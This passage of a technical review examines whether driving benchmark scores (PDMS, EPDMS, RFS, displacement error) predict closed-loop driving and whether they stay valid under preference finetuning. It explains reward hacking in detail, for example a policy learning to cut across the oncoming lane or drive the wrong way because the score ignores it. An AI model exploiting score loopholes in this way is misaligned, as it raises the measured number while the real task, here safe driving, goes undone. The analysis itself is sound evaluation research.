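The logged drive and the policy's plan are also different kinds of evidence, because the recording shows how the drive ended, while nobody has driven the five seconds in the plan. Showing that the policy is safer than human drivers requires crash rates for both, measured on comparable roads.

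### When people prefer something other than safety

A preference score may be unrelated to safety, depending on what the judges were asked. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), a group that includes the carmaker Li Auto, developed TrajHF to make a planner drive more aggressively. They used records of drivers taking control from the system, sorted into classes such as "too conservative", to find situations where driving styles differ. They then assembled 4,489 clips of aggressive human driving, labelled mostly by software with manual spot checks. The training program sampled eight trajectories per scene and used a distance formula to reward those closest to the aggressive driver's path, so the reward measured similarity to human driving selected for its style.

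The researchers evaluated the finetuned policy on 199 clips they chose in which the original policy was far from the desired style. Five annotators compared trajectories without knowing which policy had produced them, and judged that the finetuned policy matched the style at least as well as the original in 75% of cases. In one published example, pedestrians or cyclists and a parked vehicle are ahead, and another vehicle is approaching in the oncoming lane. The original policy follows behind the pedestrians or cyclists, while the finetuned policy moves into the oncoming lane to pass them. In another example, the finetuned policy passes a vulnerable road user much faster than the original policy did.

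In normal scenes, finetuning with reinforcement learning also reduced the policy's average distance from the human path from 1.04 to 0.91 metres, while ordinary imitation of the aggressive clips increased it to 1.23 metres. The researchers report no collision rate for either finetuned version. They cite a NAVSIM score of 94.0 as evidence that the method preserves key planning constraints, but that score appears to belong to a model trained without Li Auto's data. If so, it doesn't measure the safety of the more aggressive policy.

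Human preferences can also contain safety information that rules miss. A driver who moves slightly out of the lane to leave room beside a stopped vehicle loses points for lane keeping under EPDMS, the rule-based NAVSIM score. Song and colleagues collected 5,730 pairs of trajectories where such judgements matter, each pairing the human driver's path with an alternative from a fixed library. The two paths differ in progress, and often in lane keeping, but both have perfect scores on the other sub-scores, including collisions.

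EPDMS matched the human choice in 41.4% of the test pairs, below the 50% expected from random choice. The researchers had selected scenes where they expected it to fail, so this figure doesn't measure its general accuracy. They also trained a vision-language model to choose between the trajectories, using some labels from GPT-5 and others from a rule that always selects the human path. The model's choices matched the test labels 76.0% of the time.

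That result needs some caution. One researcher labelled the whole test set and discarded the pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. In the remaining 1,166 pairs, the researcher preferred the human driver's path 912 times, or 78.2%. A judge that recognised the human path and always chose it would therefore do slightly better than the trained model. Swapping the order of the two trajectories also changed the model's choice in about 18% of pairs. The dataset is good evidence that people and fixed rules disagree about lane changes and pace, but it can't show which of them predicts crashes, because neither trajectory in a pair crashes.

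### A risk score beside the preference score

In the pedestrian example, a simple collision check would catch the plan that runs 4 metres too far but pass the one that stops half a metre short, which also scores 10. A measure of how narrowly a plan avoids a collision would complement both the collision check and the preference score. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose one called FutureRisk in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*. It scores a trajectory from 0 to 1 using the recorded movements of everyone nearby.

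For each nearby road user, the method estimates how much time the car needs to avoid a collision. It starts from a physical formula:

$$\tau = t_{\mathrm{react}} + \frac{v_{\mathrm{close}}}{a_{\mathrm{avail}}} + \epsilon$$

Here $t_{\mathrm{react}}$ is the reaction time, $v_{\mathrm{close}}$ is how fast the gap is closing, $a_{\mathrm{avail}}$ is the available deceleration and $\epsilon$ is a margin for uncertainty. With a reaction time of 1 second, a closing speed of 10 m/s, braking at 5 m/s² and no margin, the car needs 3 seconds. A neural network adjusts the typical value to the situation by at most a factor of two in either direction.

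The network also estimates when a critical event is likely to occur, meaning a collision or unusually hard braking or swerving by either party. The risk $R_j$ from road user $j$ is high if such an event is likely to come sooner than the required time. After a further limited correction, the method combines the risks:

$$R = 1 - \prod_j (1 - R_j)$$

Two road users with risks of 0.3 and 0.2 give a total of 0.44. Because every additional road user raises the total, totals are comparable only between trajectories in the same scene with the same traffic. A developer could compare trajectories this way before and after preference finetuning and look for scenes where both RFS and FutureRisk went up.

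Luo and colleagues tested the score on 1,656 four-second examples from DeepAccident, a dataset of simulated crashes and near-crashes. Given one trajectory with a collision and one without, FutureRisk gave the colliding one the higher score 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the best existing measure they tried, a form of time to collision. Among trajectories without a collision, the score was only weakly related to how hard the drivers had to brake or swerve, with a rank correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.36 for an older rule-based measure.

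The scale is also hard to interpret. The researchers took a real collision from the dataset and moved the car's path sideways in small steps until it had 6 metres of extra room. The score changed smoothly, as they intended, but it varied by only 0.19 in total, so hitting something and missing it by a wide margin received similar scores.

Four planners were also compared on 13 to 15 clips each. FutureRisk and the collision rate ranked two of them, UniAD and VAD, in opposite order, almost entirely because of one clip. In that clip, VAD's distance from another road user fell from 57.8 metres to 3.4 metres without a collision during the four-second window, and its FutureRisk score was 0.975. UniAD collided after 0.6 seconds and scored 0.962. FutureRisk detected a dangerous approach that the collision check missed, but rated it slightly worse than an actual crash.

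## How well do open-loop metrics predict closed-loop driving?

RFS and displacement error both score a policy's plan without executing it. A closed-loop test lets the policy drive, but it takes hours per model and needs a full simulator, so developers often compare policies by open-loop scores instead. The reliability of that comparison depends on which score they use and how much the policies differ.

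### Three formulas

*NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, scores a single four-second plan against recorded traffic as follows:

$$\mathrm{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

Every term lies between 0 and 1, and papers usually multiply the result by 100.

- $NC$ (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object.
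- $DAC$ (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road.
- $EP$ (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely cover.
- $TTC$ (time to collision) is 0 if the car ever comes too close to a collision, assuming it holds its speed and heading.
- $C$ (comfort) is 0 if the car accelerates, brakes or turns too sharply.

*iPad* (Guo, Wu et al., 2025), a paper on a driving policy of the same name, lists the official limits. The time to collision must not fall below one second, and a policy that brakes harder than 4.05 m/s² loses the comfort points, even in an emergency.

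A plan that avoids collisions, stays on the road and covers 80% of the possible distance scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. A plan that stands still when it could have driven on scores 0.58, as does one that makes full progress but comes within a second of a collision.

The second version of the benchmark uses the extended score:

$$\mathrm{EPDMS} = NC \times DAC \times DDC \times TLC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}$$

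*DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains the added terms. $DDC$ penalises driving in the wrong direction, and $TLC$ penalises running a red light. $LK$ penalises staying too far from the lane centre for too long, except at intersections. $EC$ penalises successive plans that differ in acceleration and jerk, and $HC$ is the remaining comfort term. Progress now makes up 31% of the weighted average instead of 42%, so standing still scores 0.69.

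EPDMS also cancels a penalty if the recorded human driver broke the same rule in that scene. Cao and colleagues added this filter to avoid penalising reasonable manoeuvres, such as briefly using the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. But it can cancel the penalty for a worse version of the same manoeuvre. If the human crossed the centre line when the road was clear, a policy that crosses it later, with a car approaching, loses no points on the direction term.

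Bench2Drive's closed-loop Driving Score (DS) comes from 220 short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator with computer-generated towns:

$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} RC_i \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} p_{ij}$$

Here $n$ is the number of routes, $RC_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the policy completes, $m_i$ is the number of infractions it commits on that route, and $p_{ij}$ is the penalty factor for the $j$-th infraction. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A policy that finishes a route after hitting a car and running a red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 on that route. A policy that finishes every route but hits a pedestrian on every tenth route scores 95 overall, so DS doesn't measure the crash rate either.

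*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that research teams calculate the driving score (DS) under two protocols. The CARLA protocol multiplies the score by 0.7 for each instance of driving too slowly. The Bench2Drive protocol reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. The Hydra-NeXt policy scores 65.89 under the CARLA protocol and 73.86 under Bench2Drive, a larger difference than the improvements reported in many papers.

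### Why a good plan can lead to bad driving

The first cause of disagreement between open-loop and closed-loop results is drift. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) explains that an open-loop test never puts the policy in the situations its own driving causes.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer a car in the CARLA simulator from camera images, while an expert program handled the throttle and brakes. They then compared each network's steering error on recorded driving with the share of trips it completed in an unfamiliar town. The correlation had a strength of only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.77 when they also measured the error on images from cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right, which look more like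 what a car sees after it has drifted off course.

Using the absolute steering error instead of the squared error raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.61. Even so, of two networks with similar average errors, one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one. The network that crashed typically mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way, and a mistake that lasts a second or two barely changes an average over hours of driving.

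Distance-based metrics also penalise valid alternatives to the recorded drive. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) examines this in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. Planners in nuPlan receive a map and the exact positions of other road users instead of camera images. In one scene, a simple rule-based planner drove safely but got a low open-loop score because it chose a different lane from the human. A learned planner predicted the human's lane correctly and scored well, but drifted off the road when it controlled the simulated car.

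Overall, the learned planner PDM-Open scored 86 in the open-loop test and 54 in closed loop with reacting traffic, while the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) scored 38 and 77. Reducing IDM's maximum acceleration from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s² raised its open-loop score to 48 and lowered its closed-loop score to 54. nuPlan's benchmark paper, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), also found that learned planners did well in open-loop tests but struggled in closed loop. PDMS largely avoids penalizing valid alternatives to the human's path, because it checks a plan for collisions and progress instead of measuring its distance from that path.

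PDMS also assumes that other road users never react. In nuPlan, other vehicles can either repeat their recorded paths or react by following the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Under IDM, a vehicle accelerates less as it approaches its target speed and brakes if the gap to the vehicle in front falls below a safety margin.

Dauner and colleagues replayed the human drives, which scored 94 among recorded traffic and 80 among reacting traffic. The human's path was the same in both tests, so the 14-point difference came entirely from the other vehicles. Some of the loss may come from IDM, the crude driver model that controls the reacting vehicles, so a simulator's drivers need checking too.

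Wang and colleagues expect replayed traffic to favour close cut-ins and very cautious driving. A close cut-in can look safe when the car behind follows its recording, though a real driver might brake hard or swerve. Very cautious driving can look good for four seconds but leave the car stuck at a junction when it has to complete a route.

The last cause is the controller that carries out the plan. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan, since the planner soon makes a new one. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 42 in the open-loop test and 92 in closed loop with reacting traffic. When Dauner and colleagues added a network that adjusted only the planned positions more than two seconds ahead, the open-loop score doubled to 84 and the closed-loop score stayed at 92.

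RFS compares plans with the graded trajectories at 3 and 5 seconds. If a car's controller works like nuPlan's, finetuning could raise RFS by changing parts of the plan that the car never follows. A change at 3 seconds often comes with a change in the first two seconds, so some of the gain would probably affect how the car drives, but RFS doesn't measure how much.

The controller can have a large effect on closed-loop performance, as Bench2Drive results for TCP show. TCP is a network that outputs both a trajectory and direct control commands. Guo and colleagues list a driving score (DS) of 30.47 for the version that uses the control commands, 59.90 for the one that follows the trajectory and 40.70 for standard TCP. They give the same open-loop displacement error, 1.70 metres, for the trajectory version and standard TCP.

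### High scores without looking at the road

On nuScenes, a dataset of real driving that many researchers used to compare end-to-end policies, a small network that received no images scored about as well on open-loop metrics as two well-known end-to-end policies, UniAD and VAD. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained the network on the car's speed, acceleration, turning angle and route command. Its average displacement error was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.46 for UniAD and 0.37 for VAD, which also received the car's motion. Its collision rate of 0.37% matched UniAD's.

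Replacing VAD's camera images with blank ones hardly changed its planning scores. About 74% of nuScenes is straight driving, where continuing as before is usually right. A check for kerb crossings showed more of a difference, with the blind network's plans crossing the kerb in 2.93% of cases and UniAD's in 1.59%.

A plan that simply holds the car's speed and direction has a PDMS of 79 on NAVSIM's unfiltered data. NAVSIM removes scenes where this plan works, along with scenes where the human driver scored badly. On the remaining scenes, the plan scores 22 and the human drives score 95. A high PDMS on NAVSIM is therefore better evidence of good driving than a low displacement error on nuScenes.

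### NAVSIM scores against Bench2Drive

Wang and colleagues tested whether PDMS predicts closed-loop results by collecting published scores for methods evaluated on both benchmarks, and found eight complete pairs. All DS values here use the Bench2Drive protocol.

| Policy | Collision term (NC) | Progress (EP) | PDMS | DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 97.8 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.81 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 59.95 |
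| WoTE | 98.5 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.71 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.86 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.15 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.77 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.15 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.02 |

The study doesn't group policies by training signal. DriveDPO, which Shang and colleagues finetuned on preference pairs built from rules and closeness to human driving, is in a longer list of 15 methods but has no NAVSIM score there, so it isn't one of the eight.

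To compare the rankings, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s ranks on the two benchmarks and $n$ is the number of policies. Identical rankings give 1, and exactly opposite ones give −1.

| Open-loop measure | Policies | ρ with DS |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement error | 7 | −0.36 |
| PDMS | 8 | 0.90 |
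| Progress (EP) | 8 | 0.83 |
| Staying on the road (DAC) | 8 | 0.71 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 8 | 0.59 |
| Collision term (NC) | 8 | 0.45 |

The correlation should be negative, because a lower displacement error should go with a higher DS. But −0.36 is weak, and with seven policies it could easily be chance (p = 0.43). These seven policies, which partly differ from the eight above, have DS values under the CARLA protocol. Recomputing the correlation from the figures printed in the paper gives −0.14, which strengthens the conclusion that displacement error predicts DS poorly.

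PDMS does much better, but its collision term contributes little to that. Wang and colleagues got the same correlation of 0.90 by multiplying only the road-departure and progress terms. One reason is that all eight policies score between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision term, which leaves little variation to correlate with closed-loop results. The collision term's correlation can also depend on a single policy. It rises from 0.45 to 0.67 when SafeDrive is left out, according to a recalculation that isn't in the paper.

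A small difference in the collision term can mean a large relative difference in the number of collisions. VADv2 loses 1.7 points on this term and SafeDrive loses 0.5, so SafeDrive has roughly 70% fewer collisions on NAVSIM if the two have a similar mix of collision types. The correlation with DS uses only ranks, so it ignores the size of this difference.

### The SafeDrive inversion

Of the eight policies compared, SafeDrive has the best NAVSIM scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. It ranks third on PDMS, NAVSIM's overall score, but only fifth on the closed-loop driving score (DS). Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 both have a higher DS, although SafeDrive beats them on every NAVSIM term in the comparison.

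Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. They say SafeDrive keeps so far from other vehicles that it drives too slowly on Bench2Drive, is penalized for it and runs out of time. The general mechanism is plausible, because a car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses little on NAVSIM, but on a longer drive it may miss a green light and fall further behind.

The explanation fits SafeDrive poorly, though. The DS figures in the comparison come from the protocol that removes slow-driving penalties from the score and relaxes the time limit. SafeDrive also has the third-highest progress score of the eight, higher than both policies that overtake it. Without a breakdown of its infractions, it is unclear whether SafeDrive crashed, got stuck or had trouble with traffic that reacted to it.

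Some of the inversion may be noise. Wang and colleagues report that scores vary by about 5 DS points between runs of the same model, and most published scores come from a single run. SafeDrive is 7.1 points behind Hydra-NeXt and 9.4 behind VADv2. SafeDrive may also be the safest driver of the three but lose points for routes it doesn't finish, because DS combines unsafe driving and unfinished routes in one number.

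### Why the correlation falls among similar policies

The eight pairs give these rank differences, in order of PDMS: 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 8, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{8 \times 63} = 0.90$$

which confirms the published value. All the disagreement lies among the five policies with the highest PDMS. Taking only those five leaves the sum of squares at 8:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{5 \times 24} = 0.60$$

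Wang and colleagues don't report this second figure, which is recalculated from their table. A random ordering of five policies would match the DS ranking at least this well 21 times in 120. The same recalculation for the collision term gives −0.10, so among the five best policies that term is essentially no help in predicting DS.

Much of the 0.90 therefore reflects large differences between weak and strong policies. UniAD scores 10 points below DriveSuprim on PDMS and 37 points below on DS, and almost any sensible metric would rank them correctly. Comparing a newly finetuned policy with the original is harder, because DPO and GRPO both keep the new policy close to the original and their scores may differ by a point or less.

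A straight line fitted to the eight pairs rises about 3.7 DS points for each point of PDMS, and the policies typically lie about 7.5 DS points from the line. This calculation isn't in the paper either. If finetuning raises PDMS by one point, the expected gain of 3.7 DS points is smaller than both this scatter and the variation between two runs of one policy.

PDMS might predict how finetuning changes a policy's driving better than it predicts differences between unrelated policies. Some of the scatter comes from policies having different network designs, cameras and training data, whereas a finetuned policy shares all of these with its parent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship within one architecture could be stronger or weaker than the one they found, so it needs to be tested separately.

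### Results within one architecture

One piece of evidence comes from Waymo's study *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). Wang and colleagues report its finding that, as the researchers increased data and computing power for one family of models, open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together. Both followed a curve of the form

$$\eta(C) = aC^b + K$$

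where $C$ is the amount of computing power, $K$ is a floor that more computing power can't lower, and $b$ is negative. According to Wang and colleagues, the relationship breaks down between different architectures.

Guo and colleagues got a less reassuring result with their own policy, iPad. It learns from expert driving to propose 64 plans, and a scoring network then chooses one. The scorer was trained using the rule-based PDMS formula, without human ratings. The researchers compared open-loop and closed-loop results on Bench2Drive for 20 saved versions of the network, chosen at random from those saved after the tenth epoch of training.

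The combined open-loop score and the progress term correlated positively with closed-loop performance. The collision and time-to-collision terms correlated negatively, so versions that avoided more collisions in the open-loop test tended to drive worse in the simulator. Guo and colleagues suspect replayed traffic is the reason. The comfort term also correlated negatively, probably because Bench2Drive contains many emergencies that require hard braking.

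The negative correlation has other possible explanations. Versions from late in one training run resemble each other closely, so small fluctuations in a nearly perfect collision score could produce it. A version that makes more progress also enters more situations where it can collide, so differences in progress may explain the correlation. Guo and colleagues correlated the collision term with DS and success rate, not with the number of closed-loop collisions, so the finding doesn't show that versions with better collision terms crashed more.

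These two studies can both be right. More data and compute tend to improve a model's predictions generally, which would lower both kinds of error. Late in training, a network may instead gain progress at the expense of caution, so a single term can move opposite to the overall result. Preference finetuning seems closer to the second case because it shifts the balance of an existing policy without making the model bigger. This is an inference, since neither study finetuned on preferences.

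A better open-loop collision term doesn't necessarily mean better closed-loop driving, even between two versions of the same network. The open-loop score is an even less reliable guide when it was also the training reward, because training can raise the score while making the driving worse.

### How well pseudo-simulation tracks closed-loop results

NAVSIM's second version is designed to narrow the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results by adding a second round of planning and vehicles that react according to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). To test this method, Cao and colleagues ran 83 planners through eight-second closed-loop simulations in nuPlan and compared the results with two four-second stages of pseudo-simulation. The planners ranged from baselines with a fixed pattern of motion to nuPlan's strongest rule-based planners and learned networks.

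The two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with the closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. Displacement error had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score. Pseudo-simulation needed about a sixth as many interactions with the environment. Its average scores were lower, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the additional failures it exposes.

When the correlation is 0.89, the typical error in predicting a planner's closed-loop score is 46% of the spread in those scores, compared with 56% when the correlation is 0.83. The second stage improves the prediction but leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one planner.

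Agreement between the two scores was also easier to reach here than it would be for a camera-based policy on the road. All 83 planners received the exact positions of everything around them, so the check didn't test whether the synthetic camera images might mislead a policy. Cao and colleagues had to leave out the traffic-light, lane-keeping and extended-comfort terms because nuPlan's closed-loop test doesn't support them. The two scores are also related by design, since *NAVSIM* describes PDMS as a reimplementation of nuPlan's closed-loop score. A high correlation shows that two short simulations can approximate a longer one under similar rules. How closely either matches real traffic is a separate question that applies to simulators in general.

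The range of policies matters here as well. Suppose a group of planners covers only a fraction $u$ of the original spread in pseudo-simulation scores, while the scatter around the trend stays the same. The correlation $r$ then falls to

$$r_u = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

A correlation of $r = 0.89$ across the full spread of planners would fall to 0.44 among planners that cover a quarter of that spread, and to 0.19 among those that cover a tenth. These calculations are illustrative, but they show that the published correlation is weak evidence about how a policy compares with its finetuned successor.

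*Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that EPDMS uses only one stage on the navtest test set and both stages on the harder navhard set, so a paper can report an EPDMS without having tested recovery. Wang and colleagues list both EPDMS and DS for five policies, and the Spearman correlation calculated from these scores is 0.40. SafeDrive is again the main exception, with the second-highest EPDMS and the lowest DS. Five policies are too few to conclude that EPDMS predicts worse than PDMS, but they provide no evidence that it predicts better.

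### The missing comparison for human ratings

None of these correlation studies includes RFS, and Waymo's own simulator experiment compared fixed trajectories, not policies that drive.

Existing scores don't show how well RFS predicts closed-loop driving. RAP, for example, has a published RFS and results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, but Wang and colleagues excluded it from their comparison because its developers used different model configurations for the two benchmarks. A useful study would save several versions of one policy before and during finetuning on human ratings, then evaluate each version with both RFS and a closed-loop simulator. Each version would need repeated runs, because the differences between versions may be smaller than the 5 points by which DS varies for a single model.

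## Does a score stay valid once the policy has been trained to raise it?

When researchers find that a score correlates with good driving, the finding applies to the plans they compared. Finetuning on that score changes which plans the policy produces and favours those the score overrates. A score can therefore rank existing policies well and still overrate a policy trained to raise it.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the problem to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once policymakers used them for control. Benchmarks weaken in the same way when developers tune a system to its raters' preferences.

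### How a rare flaw becomes common behaviour

In an invented example, two plans take a left-hand bend on a two-way road where traffic keeps right. One slows down, stays in its lane and covers 80% of the possible distance, so its PDMS is 0.92. The other cuts across the oncoming lane, which straightens the car's path and lets it keep its speed. PDMS gives no weight to driving on the wrong side, so if the recording contains no oncoming vehicle, this plan passes every check and scores 1.0.

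Suppose the imitation-trained policy cuts the corner once in 1,000 samples and otherwise slows down. Researchers who scored its ordinary output would hardly notice. The best policy under the penalised objective from the first section multiplies each plan's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. With $\beta = 0.01$, the reward difference of 1/12 multiplies the odds of cutting the corner by about 4,160, which raises that plan's share from 0.1% to 81%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the share rises to only 0.2%. Real training moves towards this optimum but seldom reaches it.

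Training a policy to raise a score can lead to reward hacking, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task. Skalse and colleagues (2022) formally define a reward as hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in testing language models, points out that reward hacking requires no intention to cheat. It can happen because training does not optimise for anything the reward leaves out.

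Using a benchmark score as the training signal is common in driving research. *LaWanle* (2026), a paper on why driving models fail at simple turns, lists Hydra-MDP, DrivoR, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-R1 as policies trained on rule-based trajectory scores. Xu and colleagues recommend matching the reward to the evaluation metric. They point out that Poutine, which was trained on RFS, gained clearly more RFS than AutoVLA, which was trained on displacement error. This is good advice for raising a benchmark score, but it makes the score weaker evidence of safety, because training on RFS would be expected to raise RFS whether or not the driving became safer.

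### DIAL: training on human ratings

DIAL, the method of Lu and colleagues, is a useful test case because its training signal came from the grades of Waymo's human raters. The researchers started with an imitation-trained policy whose sampled plans clustered around a single manoeuvre, so GRPO had few differences to learn from.

They therefore trained the network to plan for a stated intent. The eight intents are to cruise, accelerate, decelerate, make a U-turn, change lanes left, change lanes right, turn left, and turn right. Simple rules assign an intent to each logged trajectory based on its shape. During finetuning, the program samples two plans for each intent and compares all 16. On the road, a small classifier would choose the intent.

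Lu and colleagues expected a policy trained directly on RFS to exploit two loopholes. One is that RFS scores only two moments, 3 and 5 seconds ahead, so they added checks at 1, 2 and 4 seconds to the training reward. The other is the maximum over the graded trajectories, which lets the policy settle for whichever well-graded trajectory is easiest to match. They replaced the maximum with a weighted sum:

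$$w_j = \frac{e^{\tau s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\tau s_k}}, \qquad \tilde{R}(t) = \sum_j w_j\, q_j(t)$$

Here $s_j$ is the grade of trajectory $j$, $w_j$ is its weight, and $q_j(t)$ is the number of points the plan earns from it at time $t$, as in the RFS formula. The constant $\tau$, set to 0.3 in the main run, controls how strongly the weights favour high grades. The weights depend only on the grades, so the policy can't change them by moving its plan.

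If the three grades are 10, 6 and 3, the weights are 0.70, 0.21 and 0.09. A plan that matches only the best trajectory earns 7.0, and one that matches only the second earns 1.3. Taking the maximum instead would give them 10 and 6, so the weighting penalises the second-best manoeuvre much more heavily.

The new reward has its own flaw, because being close to a badly graded trajectory adds a little reward. A plan inside all three rectangles earns 8.6, more than a plan that matches only the best trajectory. The rectangles at 3 and 5 seconds are also no narrower than before, so in the earlier pedestrian example, the plan that brakes late and hits her would still count as a perfect match with the safe stop at both times.

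### A peak, then a decline

The researchers split 438 graded sequences into 338 for training and 100 for testing. On the test sequences, standard RFS rose from 7.696 to 8.211, a gain of 0.515. The abstract gives the starting value as 7.681, which would make the gain 0.530.

They also finetuned four versions that sampled all 16 plans for one intent. These differed in how the program chose that intent.

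| Intent used in each group | Best held-out RFS | RFS on all 438 sequences at that point |
|---|---|---|
| All eight (DIAL) | 8.211 | 8.631 |
| One, at random | 7.992 | 8.035 |
| One, predicted by the classifier | 7.864 | 8.331 |
| One, taken from the logged drive | 7.783 | 7.733 |
| One, taken from the top-graded trajectory | 7.728 | 7.545 |

All four single-intent versions peaked and then declined. When DIAL reached its best score, they trailed it by 0.67 to 1.98 points. That put them between about 6.2 and 7.5, all below their starting score of 7.696. In the version that used the classifier, RFS on the training scenes kept rising to 8.156 while held-out RFS fell. DIAL also declined after its peak, but only modestly.

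The score of 8.631 for all 438 sequences includes the 338 that DIAL trained on. If it is a plain average, the score on the training sequences alone rose from about 7.27 to 8.76, a gain of 1.48. The held-out gain was about a third of that. The gap was wider for Curious-VLA, another policy that Lu and colleagues finetuned on the same ratings. Its score rose by 1.33 on all the sequences but by 0.146 on the held-out ones.

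Even the held-out result is somewhat optimistic, because Lu and colleagues used the same 100 sequences to choose the checkpoint and reported the best of several values of $\tau$ and group sizes. If the standard deviation between scenes is 2 points, as assumed earlier, the standard error of a 100-scene average is 0.2 points.

When training scores rise while held-out scores fall, the policy is overfitting, meaning that it has learned behavior that suits the training scenes and fails elsewhere. The researchers call this pattern the standard signature of reward hacking, but a policy that exploited the scoring formula would score well on new scenes too, because the formula is the same there.

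The experiment can't show whether the two changes to the reward worked, because standard RFS ignores the middle of the plan and wouldn't register an improvement there. Finetuning reached a held-out RFS of 7.990 without either change, 7.965 with only the extra times added, and 8.147 with only the weighted sum. Lu and colleagues report no collision rate and no closed-loop test for DIAL.

### Where a score loses information

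In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) looked directly for loopholes by comparing released policies from before and after optimisation on behaviour that the scores might miss. All the rewards were rule-based, mostly PDMS or a close variant, and none used human judgements. The findings therefore apply to human ratings only by analogy, although RFS also has thresholds and omissions.

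They divide scoring into four stages:

| Stage | What happens | Example from PDMS |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | A simulated controller tries to follow the plan | The controller smooths out a zigzag |
| Measurement | The scorer computes quantities from the resulting motion | Peak jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes |
| Subscore mapping | A rule turns each quantity into a subscore | Jerk below 4.13 m/s³ passes |
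| Aggregation | A formula combines the subscores | Comfort counts for 2 parts in 12 |

If $u$ is the plan, and $T$, $m$, $h$ and $G$ are the four stages in order, the score is

$$S(u) = G\big(h(m(T(u)))\big)$$

A difference between two plans has to survive all four stages to affect the score. For a behaviour $D_k$ with subscore $c_k = h_k(D_k)$,

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial D_k} = \frac{\partial G}{\partial c_k}\, h_k'(D_k)$$

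The first factor is zero if the formula leaves out the behaviour. The second is zero wherever the rule gives different values the same subscore, as a pass mark does.

A threshold can contribute very little to a score. Only 410 of 291,504 evaluated plans (0.14%) failed the comfort term, and one of its six checks can never fail because the simulated car's lateral acceleration is always zero. Zhu and colleagues examined 800 candidate plans from the policy DiffusionDrive v2 in each of 450 scenes. In 274 scenes, multiple plans tied for the highest PDMS, typically about 147 of them, and some of the tied plans zigzagged far more than others.

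The controller also keeps some differences between plans from affecting PDMS, which is calculated from the simulated car's motion. Smoothing DiffusionDrive v2's plans removed at least 70% of the zigzagging but changed the mean PDMS by less than 0.01. Finetuning ReCogDrive-2B, a vision-language driving policy, raised the peak acceleration in its plans from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

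### Driving the wrong way at no cost

To test for omission, Zhu and colleagues built pairs of trajectories that differed in direction of travel but nearly matched on everything PDMS measures. They shifted a route-following trajectory sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres, keeping the speed the same, so that the car drove against the direction of traffic. They kept only the pairs in which both trajectories avoided collisions, stayed on the road, made nearly equal progress and had identical time-to-collision and comfort scores.

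This left 42 pairs from 37 scenes. The wrong-way trajectories travelled an average of 8.80 metres against the direction marked on the map, yet the mean difference in PDMS was 0.000019. When the researchers recalculated the scores using driving direction as a multiplier, as EPDMS does, the wrong-way trajectories lost 0.797 on average.

The pairs show that nothing in PDMS would stop finetuning from moving a policy toward driving the wrong way. They are artificial, so they don't show how often a policy does this. Among the released policies, finetuning caused such a shift to a small extent. The table compares ReCogDrive-2B with NoRD, another vision-language policy, before and after finetuning on PDMS.

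| Measure | ReCogDrive-2B | NoRD |
|---|---|---|
| PDMS | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.738 → 0.846 |
| EPDMS of the same plans | 0.834 → 0.854 | 0.715 → 0.812 |
| Direction compliance | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.946 → 0.963 |
| Lane keeping | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.813 → 0.827 |
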